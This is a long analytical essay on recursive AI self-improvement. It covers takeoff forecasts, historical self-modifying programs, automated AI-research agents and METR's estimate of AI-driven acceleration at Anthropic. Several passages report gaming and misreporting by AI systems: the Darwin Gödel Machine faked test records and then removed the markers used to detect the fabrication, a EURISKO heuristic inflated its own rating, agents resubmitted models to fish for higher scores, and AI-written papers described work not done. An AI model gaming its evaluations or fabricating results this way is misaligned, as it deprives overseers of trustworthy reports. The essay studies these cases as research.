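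Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots, whereas Hall's scientific community relied on members with different biases. A company could run several models or give the copies different instructions, but it is unclear whether this would produce as much variety as a human research field has.

Chan and colleagues argue that having many more and faster researchers should greatly speed up AI progress, because progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today or they worked a tenth as fast. This comparison shows that researchers' work matters now, but it is weaker evidence about a much larger workforce, because the ten-thousandth person to join a field usually adds less than the hundredth.

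### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, turned the argument from copies into a month-by-month story. The AI Futures Project based it on extrapolated trends, war games and comments from experts. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The numbers and speeds of copies given below appear in Knowt's study notes, also titled *AI 2027*.

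| When | AI system | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 | OpenBrain builds the world's biggest data centres. Agent-1 uses 200 times as much training compute as GPT-4. |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 200,000 copies work at 30 times human speed, and AI progress becomes four times as fast. |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher | 300,000 copies work at 50 times human speed. |
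| End of 2027 | Later systems | Superintelligence arrives. |

In this scenario, a superhuman coder is as productive as a company would be with 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its current best and working 30 times as fast. A superhuman AI researcher can also replace the people who decide what to try, well enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

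Agent-3's copies do as much programming as 6 million people, a figure close to Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI. Yet progress becomes only four times as fast, because OpenBrain lacks the compute to test all their ideas. The scenario therefore does not assume that progress increases in proportion to the number of workers.

In *AI 2027*, people still direct the research when Agent-3 arrives. The story starts with AI assistants much weaker than human researchers and reaches superintelligence only at the end. Whether the steps could follow one another within months is a separate question. During the writing, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, although he still considered 2027 the most likely single year. Others on the team had later dates. The essay suggests reading the story as roughly an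 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four-fifths of the possibilities are slower.

### The AI Futures Model and its three stages

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a more careful model, the *AI Futures Model*, which divides the rise to superintelligence into three stages. Each stage requires a different level of AI to begin.

| Stage | AI needed at the start | What people still do |
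|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | Today's programming assistants | Direct the research and do a shrinking share of the coding |
| Automating research judgement | An Automated Coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff | Choose experiments and interpret the results |
| The intelligence explosion | A superhuman AI researcher, with judgement equal to the best human researcher's | Nothing that the research needs |

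The loop can therefore begin with today's AI, but people remain part of it for the first two stages. AI reaches the starting threshold, where it can carry on without them, at the beginning of the third. This threshold is higher than the phrase "human-level AI researchers" suggests, because an AI with only a typical researcher's judgement would not meet it. Some people do have the required judgement, although the AI must combine it with superhuman coding.

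The model forecasts the Automated Coder by extending a trend that METR measures. METR times skilled people on programming tasks, then finds the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. Nobody knows how long a task AI would have to complete before it could replace a whole coding staff. Kokotajlo was unsure whether one month would be enough or whether it would take a hundred years.

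The second stage concerns research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. An Automated Coder lets people carry out their experiments faster, but it may not be able to pick the ones worth running. This stage is short if the AI already has fairly good taste when it takes over the coding, or if its taste improves quickly. It is longer if a shortage of compute for experiments keeps the faster coding from helping much.

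In the third stage, the AI's better taste helps it produce a successor with still better taste. Progress keeps speeding up only if taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. Taste doesn't improve that fast under the median settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the AI's contribution to the speed of research would take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings speed up in 38% of the simulations. Even if they slow down, more compute could still lead to superintelligence, but this would usually take longer.

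After adjusting for factors the model leaves out, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. So he thought a hard takeoff less likely than a slower one, even though he expected AI to automate research completely. Only some of the model's settings come from data, and the rest are guesses.

The new model also gave later dates than the old one. With median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from a smaller boost from AI before that point. The old model contained an unnoticed assumption that software would not become harder to improve as it got better. Another year came from including the compute that experiments need, and the rest from slower growth in computers and staff and from changes to other settings.

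### How the forecasts changed during 2026

The forecasts then moved steadily earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. AI had been getting better at long programming tasks faster than they expected. Anthropic's new model Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

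In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a forecasting method based on how much faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making them twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He expected the gain to double every five months and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

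The result depends heavily on the starting value, which nobody knew well. METR found speed-ups between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study, but thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4, which was probably too high. With Kokotajlo's other guesses unchanged, a starting value of 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030, and a starting value of 4 gives autumn 2027.

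| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The change in November is larger than the table suggests, because a superhuman AI researcher is a more advanced milestone than an Automated Coder. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks would arrive before 2028.

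Their main reason was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. The speedup put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

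Lifland and colleagues then extended the trends in several ways. Simple extrapolations of research taste, automation at Anthropic and staff's self-reported productivity gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also ran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations that matched the new speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. In the middle case of these simulations, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. In the model, an AI at that level can speed up research a great deal but still needs people.

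The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since METR's report and the automation figures both describe the same company. Lifland and colleagues warned that staff might overestimate their productivity. They also said they had done their analysis in a hurry and might have made errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions. They could not determine why their model had been wrong in August.

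Outsiders also cannot easily check the central figure, METR's estimate of how much of the speed-up is due to AI. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the estimate, and METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who works at METR, calling for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Kokotajlo had complained in December 2025 that there were no regular, high-quality measurements of how much AI helps programmers, which he thought would be a better basis for forecasting.

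Earlier in 2026, the group had estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that this average rested mostly on benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that the measured boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. In the November estimate, this boost was ahead of the scenario. AI's effect on research may have grown very quickly in those months, but some of the change probably comes from different ways of measuring it.

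In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks forecasts of this kind rely too much on tidy tests. He takes data from inside OpenAI and Google to suggest that AI can complete only much shorter tasks in real research than in tests. From June to October, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because it had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's estimate is about Anthropic alone, so the disagreement may partly reflect differences between companies.

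In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks forecasters were broadly right to move their dates earlier, though he worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks forecasters should have made many of these changes months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their progress. His estimate is still high, and like the forecasters' estimates, it does not assume that a superintelligence has to come first.

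### An explosion driven by software

The view that automated research could set off an intelligence explosion has spread beyond a few forecasters. The 22 people who signed the paper by Chan and colleagues in September 2026 include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of advances compressed into months or less.

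Proponents of this view focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while new hardware takes years. Each advance in AI speeds up a larger share of the research, so people matter less over time.

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does all the research, today's rate of efficiency gains would expand the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. They base this on the price of running AI at a fixed level of ability, which has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If better software accounted for the entire fall, a hundredfold gain would take about two years at the slowest rate and eight months at the fastest. Cheaper hardware accounted for some of it, so software alone would take longer.

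These figures describe growth in the workforce, not in the speed of progress. New ideas may become harder to find, experiments may need more compute or data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training a large model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on these obstacles preliminary and mixed. They calculate that if returns to research stayed in line with past data and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They thought AI did not yet help with research enough to start an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

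Only AI companies have much of the evidence that could settle the matter. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast AI is improving and what limits its progress. They also want to know how companies divide their spending among researchers, experiments and AI that does research, to better estimate what extra research effort achieves.

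### What this view accepts from Hall

Advocates of this view can accept Hall's calculation for a single human-level AI, and his conclusion that unlimited self-improvement needs a community of AIs as good as research scientists. They reject only the claim that the process must begin with a superhuman mind.

Millions of AI researchers that think at thirty times human speed and never rest might, as a group, already amount to a superintelligence, so a critic could still call the argument circular. But people can create that group without a superintelligence's help, by copying one AI and buying enough chips to run the copies. The AI they copy has to be as good as the best human researchers. That may be difficult to achieve, but a takeoff is not supposed to explain how it happens.

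## Whether programs can improve themselves before they surpass people

Experiments can help answer whether an AI has to match the best human researchers before it can keep improving without them. Since the 1970s, programmers have built programs that improve themselves or other AI, most of them far below human level. For each one, it matters what the program could change, what judged the changes, how much it gained and why it stopped. Nearly all of them improved something, so some improvement takes very little intelligence, but the starting threshold concerns improvement that continues.

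### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford University, created the two early programs that Hall thought had come closest. One of them, AM (short for Automated Mathematician), dates from 1976. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and more than two hundred heuristics, which are rules of thumb for making new concepts and judging which are interesting.

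AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code and made new concepts by changing the code. For example, its test for whether two lists are equal compared them item by item. When AM removed the comparison of items, the code tested only whether two lists have the same length, which gave AM the concept of number. Another heuristic was to look at extreme cases, and looking at numbers with very few divisors led AM to the primes. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, though it could not prove anything.

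AM's discoveries then dwindled. Lenat had written its heuristics with sets in mind, so they helped less as AM moved on to numbers, and AM could not write better ones. His next program, EURISKO, could change its heuristics as well as its concepts. In 1981 it designed a fleet for a national tournament of a complicated space-war game, testing its designs in simulated battles. Lenat won with that fleet, and won again the next year under changed rules. He had weeded out bad ideas along the way, and gave himself about 60% of the credit.

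Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown later explained why both programs had stopped making progress. AM had worked because Lisp is close to mathematics, so a small change to the code for one mathematical concept often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics needed much longer code, and small changes to it mostly produced nonsense. EURISKO did better only after Lenat devised a more suitable language for describing heuristics, so a person had to supply the most important improvement. Lenat came to think that such programs lacked ordinary knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he began a project to write it all down by hand.

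Hall described the same limit as a search problem. If a design has five parts with 20 options for each, a computer can try all 3.2 million versions, but with ten parts there are about 10 trillion. Unless a program gets better at guessing which changes are worth trying, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Hall saw the same limit in genetic programming, which changes and recombines programs at random and keeps the best.

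### Compilers and the Gödel machine

Yudkowsky's example of self-improvement that stalls is a compiler that processes its own code. Yampolskiy suggests that it might gain perhaps 20% the first time and 3% the second, with the gains soon falling to zero. These figures are illustrative. If each later gain were also 15% of the one before, the compiler would never become more than about 24% faster than the original. Improvements are easy to check, since the new code must do the same job in less time. The gains stop because a faster compiler still has the same fixed set of optimizations.

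In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design with no fixed list. His Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. It works as follows:

1. The machine runs an ordinary program for its task, alongside a second program that searches for proofs.
2. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its own code, its surroundings and the reward it is supposed to maximise.
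3. The search looks for a proof that switching to some particular new code now would bring more expected reward than keeping the old code and searching further.
4. If it finds one, the machine switches. The new code may include a better way of searching for proofs.

In theory, a Gödel machine needs almost no initial ability to start improving itself, because its first version can go through proofs one by one without any insight. But the number of candidate proofs doubles with every added bit of length. There are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits, roughly the length of a 12-letter word, and a computer that checked a trillion of them a second would need 40 billion years. Yampolskiy classes the Gödel machine with brute-force methods that would find the best solution in theory but are not feasible in practice.

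Proof is also the wrong standard for most improvements to AI. Whether a new training method works depends on data and on the world, and nobody has axioms that describe either well enough to prove it. Researchers adopt a method because it did better in tests. A machine that accepted only proven improvements would reject nearly every advance that has made language models more capable.

### Programs that use a language model to guess

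Two systems from 2025 used testing instead of proof, and a language model instead of blind search. The model was trained on a great deal of code written by people, so its changes are much more likely to make sense than AM's were.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses Google's Gemini models to improve programs. A user supplies a program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve runs each new version that Gemini proposes, stores the good ones, and includes some of them in the prompt for the next change. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

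AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, made an important calculation in Gemini's own training 23% faster. This shortened the whole training by 1%, which is less than a day in a three-month run. The calculation took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so no improvement to it alone could have saved more than about 5%. AlphaEvolve helped to build its successor, but the help was far too small to sustain a cycle of self-improvement, and people still chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs.

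The Darwin Gödel Machine, from researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, modified itself more directly. It began as a simple coding agent, a program that gives a language model tools for reading and editing code. The agent analyzed its failures, proposed a change to its own code, and tested the new version on programming tasks. The system kept earlier versions in an archive, so a version with a mediocre score could still be developed into a good one. After 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%. Its score on a test covering several programming languages rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

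The tests measured programming, which the agent also needed to improve itself, so an agent that scored higher should also have been better at self-improvement. The researchers checked this with a control in which the original agent wrote all the changes, and the control gained less. This is a small but real case of recursive self-improvement by a system well below the best human programmers. The agent learned to edit files more precisely and to make several attempts and pick the best, but it could not retrain its language model, and such gains run out once the agent is making the best use of the model it has.

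### Agents that run their own experiments

By 2026, AI agents were also changing the models themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that retrains language models to reduce safety failures with very little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open research problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and tried again, and did better than human researchers.

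*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the fullest results. In the study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and being tricked by users into helping with something harmful. Five agents worked on each failure at the same time. Each read a survey of earlier research, wrote up a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and shared the result with the others. They could choose any training method and build their own data but could not copy answers from a stronger model.

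A separate program scored each method on three to five tests per failure, measuring how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed. It combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on one test and nothing on another scored zero. It also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting loopholes in a task). They also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

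Chen and colleagues then gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to come up with ideas on seven of the ten failures. The AI agents worked for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On the tricks that get models to help with harmful requests, the best AI method reached 67% and the best human idea 10%.

The comparison favors the agents because the researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the AI's figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. It is better evidence for the value of cheap trial and error, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their final scores.

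The agents mostly searched among familiar methods. For flattery, 98% of their proposals used one technique from the existing literature. When the experimenters removed the survey of earlier research, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 29% to 21%. When they stopped the agents from reading one another's results, it fell from 23% to 17%. These were single runs, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the results fit Hall's view that learning without limit belongs to a community. Much of what this community of agents knew came from people.

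In another experiment that bears on the circularity objection, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%. So a weaker AI can improve a stronger one without being able to do everything the stronger one can. However, the training improved the model's behaviour, not its intelligence, and people had chosen the ten failures and built the audit that measured them.

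### When the program exploits its judge

An AI that works to raise a score may do so in ways that have nothing to do with the task. One of EURISKO's heuristics became highly rated by listing itself among those responsible for other heuristics' discoveries. The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes faked a record of having run its tests. When the researchers told it to stop fabricating results, one version removed the markers they used to detect the fabrication.

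Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the cheating affected the reported methods, because the agents never saw the test questions and another AI reviewed their code. But people had to design those precautions. A system that keeps improving without people would have to prevent cheating on its own tests, or it would mostly get better at passing them.

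Self-improvement is harder when the work has no test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if the AI doing the research is not trying to deceive anyone, because it could make mistakes that human reviewers also miss.

A test at Carnegie Mellon University suggests that AI agents working without human help still report their work inaccurately. Inc. Russia reported that nine AI systems worked on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Of the 135 papers they produced, 114 failed a check on scientific integrity, most often because they described work the AI had not done. The exact count is doubtful because an AI did the checking, and scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two-thirds of the time. An AI that misreports its experiments would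 be poorly suited to repeated self-improvement, because its successor would build on results that do not exist.

### Research taste with and without a score

In the AI Futures Model, research taste is the last thing people contribute to AI research. Two 2026 tests of different parts of research taste gave nearly opposite results.

Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well an AI designs experiments once somebody has chosen the problem, using eight open-ended tasks in AI research. The AI under test decided which experiments to run, and a separate agent, the same for every model, wrote the code. The AI could use up to 40 hours on an H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the tasks, at least two on each, and Sherburn compared the AI with the best human attempt. A researcher who reaches the same score with half the computing time counts as having twice the taste.

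Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 times the expert level at about a thirtieth of the cost, so it could match in about 17 hours of computing what the expert did in 40. With only eight tasks, the 95% interval is wide, running from 1.15 to 4.37, or from 35 hours down to 9. The trend is also unclear because it depends on the measure. The taste of the leading models, measured by computing time, has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, but the pace did not change when measured by final score. The difference may arise because, when extra experiments add little to a score, a slightly better result can correspond to a large saving in computing.

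*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether an AI can tell good research proposals from bad ones before anyone tries them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher with strong confidence scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time.

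The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. This is barely distinguishable from chance, because guessing would average 50% and, with 92 pairs, would score between 40% and 60% in about 19 tests out of 20. Every other model was within that range. The models were released between about October 2025 and the summer of 2026, and over that period their ability to judge proposals did not obviously improve along with their other abilities.

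Some of the failure looks superficial. Models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. With that question hidden, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

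The human standard is also unreliable. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Baig and colleagues raised the figure by keeping the clearest cases, and the models, unlike the researchers, could not discuss their judgments. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Nobody carried out the projects, so the test measures agreement with experts and cannot show who was right. It also cannot show whether a model that scored at chance had poor taste or just different taste.

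The two tests suggest that current AI is at least as good as experts at making progress on a problem with a clear score, but probably worse at judging which problems are worth working on. The tests also differ in subject, so the difference in results may partly reflect something specific to safety research. But if AI research as a whole needs the judgement that TASTE tries to measure, the models of summer 2026 had not reached the starting threshold.

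### Whether AI research is like mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks AI research may need much less of this judgement than people suppose. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he points to AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026, a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward.

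The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI still shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel took this as support for his own view, because AI had solved a Millennium problem without that ability. He thinks the ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians often value a proof mainly for the ideas it brings, whereas AI companies want training recipes that work, whether or not anyone knows why. His example is the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Its main ingredient was known before 2017, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that somebody could have put the pieces together two years earlier. Persistence and wide reading, both of which AI has in plenty, might have been enough.

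The comparison also bears on Hall's claim that inventing better AI takes the full range of human abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that a system able to solve Millennium problems could not replace his video editor. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. AI can therefore become superhuman at one demanding kind of research, mathematics, while remaining well short of human level in ordinary jobs. If the same is possible in AI research, a takeoff could start from a system far short of superintelligence.

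The comparison's weak point is how each field checks its results. A proof checker can confirm a formal proof of any length with near certainty, usually quickly and with little computing power, however the AI found it. Checking a training recipe means training a model. The result depends partly on luck, which is why the agents resubmitted the same model, and a recipe that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Checking a research plan is harder still, because somebody has to carry it out first.

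Cindy Wu, whose reply Patel discusses, thinks most of the work is defining a score that captures what people want, which somebody has to do before an AI can improve it. Patel answered that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. He added that, according to a study he paid for, better data explains more of the progress in basic training since 2019 than better network designs do. He said the data improved mainly through better filtering and machine-written text. Researchers with no special knowledge of other fields can do that work, so perhaps AI can too.

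His measures are useful, but the experiments with automated researchers also support Wu. Chen and colleagues found that a model's gains on a single test did not carry over to others. They needed several tests for each failure and had to check each test carefully before using it. Patel himself had made a related point in March, writing in *Terence Tao* that science can take decades to recognise a correct idea, and that Copernicus's model of the solar system at first predicted the planets less accurately than the theory it replaced. A system that kept only the ideas that scored best would have rejected that model.

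The analogy holds best for the large part of AI research that involves raising scores on a known measure. A sudden advance like the one in mathematics is quite likely there, and AlphaEvolve and the automated researchers may be its beginning. The analogy is much weaker for deciding what to measure next. How far AI could go without people therefore depends on how long the present measures remain good guides, which nobody knows.

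### A result that would locate the threshold

The companies' own milestones do not show whether programs can improve themselves before they surpass people. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary, reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra to be the first model it had released outside the company to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework described that level as roughly like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such an assistant speeds up researchers but does not replace them, so it falls short of the starting threshold.

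A direct test would start with an AI of known ability and a fixed amount of computing power. The AI would have to train a successor without help, including deciding what to try and what to measure. The successor would do the same, and so on for at least five generations, because early gains can soon stop, as the compiler's did after 20% and 3%. People would write the final tests in advance and keep them hidden. In a control run, the original AI would build every generation. Comparing the two runs would show how much of the gain came from having a better builder.

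Repeating this with weaker and stronger starting systems would place the threshold between the strongest system whose successors stopped improving and the weakest whose successors kept improving. If only systems better than every human researcher kept improving, Hall would be right that people have to build something superhuman first. If a system at the level of an ordinary researcher kept improving, the circularity objection would fail even for a single AI working alone. If one copy of an AI stalled but ten thousand copies working together did not, the threshold would depend on the number of copies as well as on ability.

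The control run of the Darwin Gödel Machine was a small version of this test, with the language model held fixed. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 was a single generation of the test and was limited to safety. A full test with small models would be affordable, but the threshold might be different for large models, and only the biggest AI companies could pay for five generations of those.

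## How much AI already speeds up AI research

It is much easier to measure whether AI already helps people improve AI than to test whether it can do so without them, because we only need to compare the pace of research now with the pace before AI could help much. The most thorough comparison so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the evaluation group released on 5 November. Anthropic was not using a superintelligence, but METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason.

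### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team, equal to two and a half full-time people, worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, the amount of computing power used in training, and measures of how efficient the training methods had become. They also saw staff numbers, spending on AI agents and counts of the code people produced. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a summary of the report, adds that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

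These unreleased models affected the result. Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR could put them on the same timeline as public models by using the day most Anthropic employees first had access.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. A single benchmark eventually becomes too easy, and scores on it stop rising even if models keep improving. This kind of index places models and benchmarks on a common scale, so a model ranks higher if it does well on tests that most others fail.

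Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic thus made about two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year.

The true uncertainty is wider than this interval. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Ability also has no natural unit, so METR had to assume how the difficulty of test questions is distributed to compare a ten-point gain in 2026 with one in 2024. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

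When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The best models are also getting close to full marks, so the benchmarks distinguish less well between recent models.

The unreleased models are the best evidence that the change is real. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic reported a figure of 1.7 when it released its model Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace. The unreleased models continued the faster trend after that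 jump, which makes a lasting change more likely.

METR based its wider judgement on the index, interviews and confidential data. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, where a person or program can check the answer, and METR was less sure about broader work. On the other hand, the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model is in practice.

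### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI by itself would make it 1.8 times as fast, since it accounts for 80% of the 100% increase. With the same share, AI alone would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 using METR's low figure of 1.3, and 2.6 using its high figure of 3. The index result of 1.9 gives 1.7, about the same factor that led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts.

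The 80% is mostly a judgement about what else could explain the change. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative, had not caused the acceleration. It thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but could try far more ideas with AI.

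Progress can also speed up with little help from AI. Epoch AI found that AI ability, as tracked by public measures, began improving faster around 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People developed that method when AI could do much less of their work than it can now. A faster trend is therefore weak evidence of self-improvement unless other evidence shows that AI caused it.

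METR's staff had not expected to find a large speed-up. Research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and AI progress depends heavily on computing power, so they thought a clear acceleration would need a remarkable increase in something else. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi. METR's result is somewhat more credible because it went against the staff's expectations.

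METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers mainly used AI as an assistant, but they described "signs of life" in more independent work, which suggested that such contributions could come soon. So by late 2026 AI was probably speeding up its own development, but people were still essential to it.

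### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in training methods, key intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR could tell readers where a missing item mattered to a conclusion, but not what the item was. Access to all the evidence would not have resolved the uncertainty, because much of what was removed had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

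Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a reasonable concern, because any rival would want to know how to double its rate of progress. But outsiders cannot tell whether a given cut protected such a secret or only the company.

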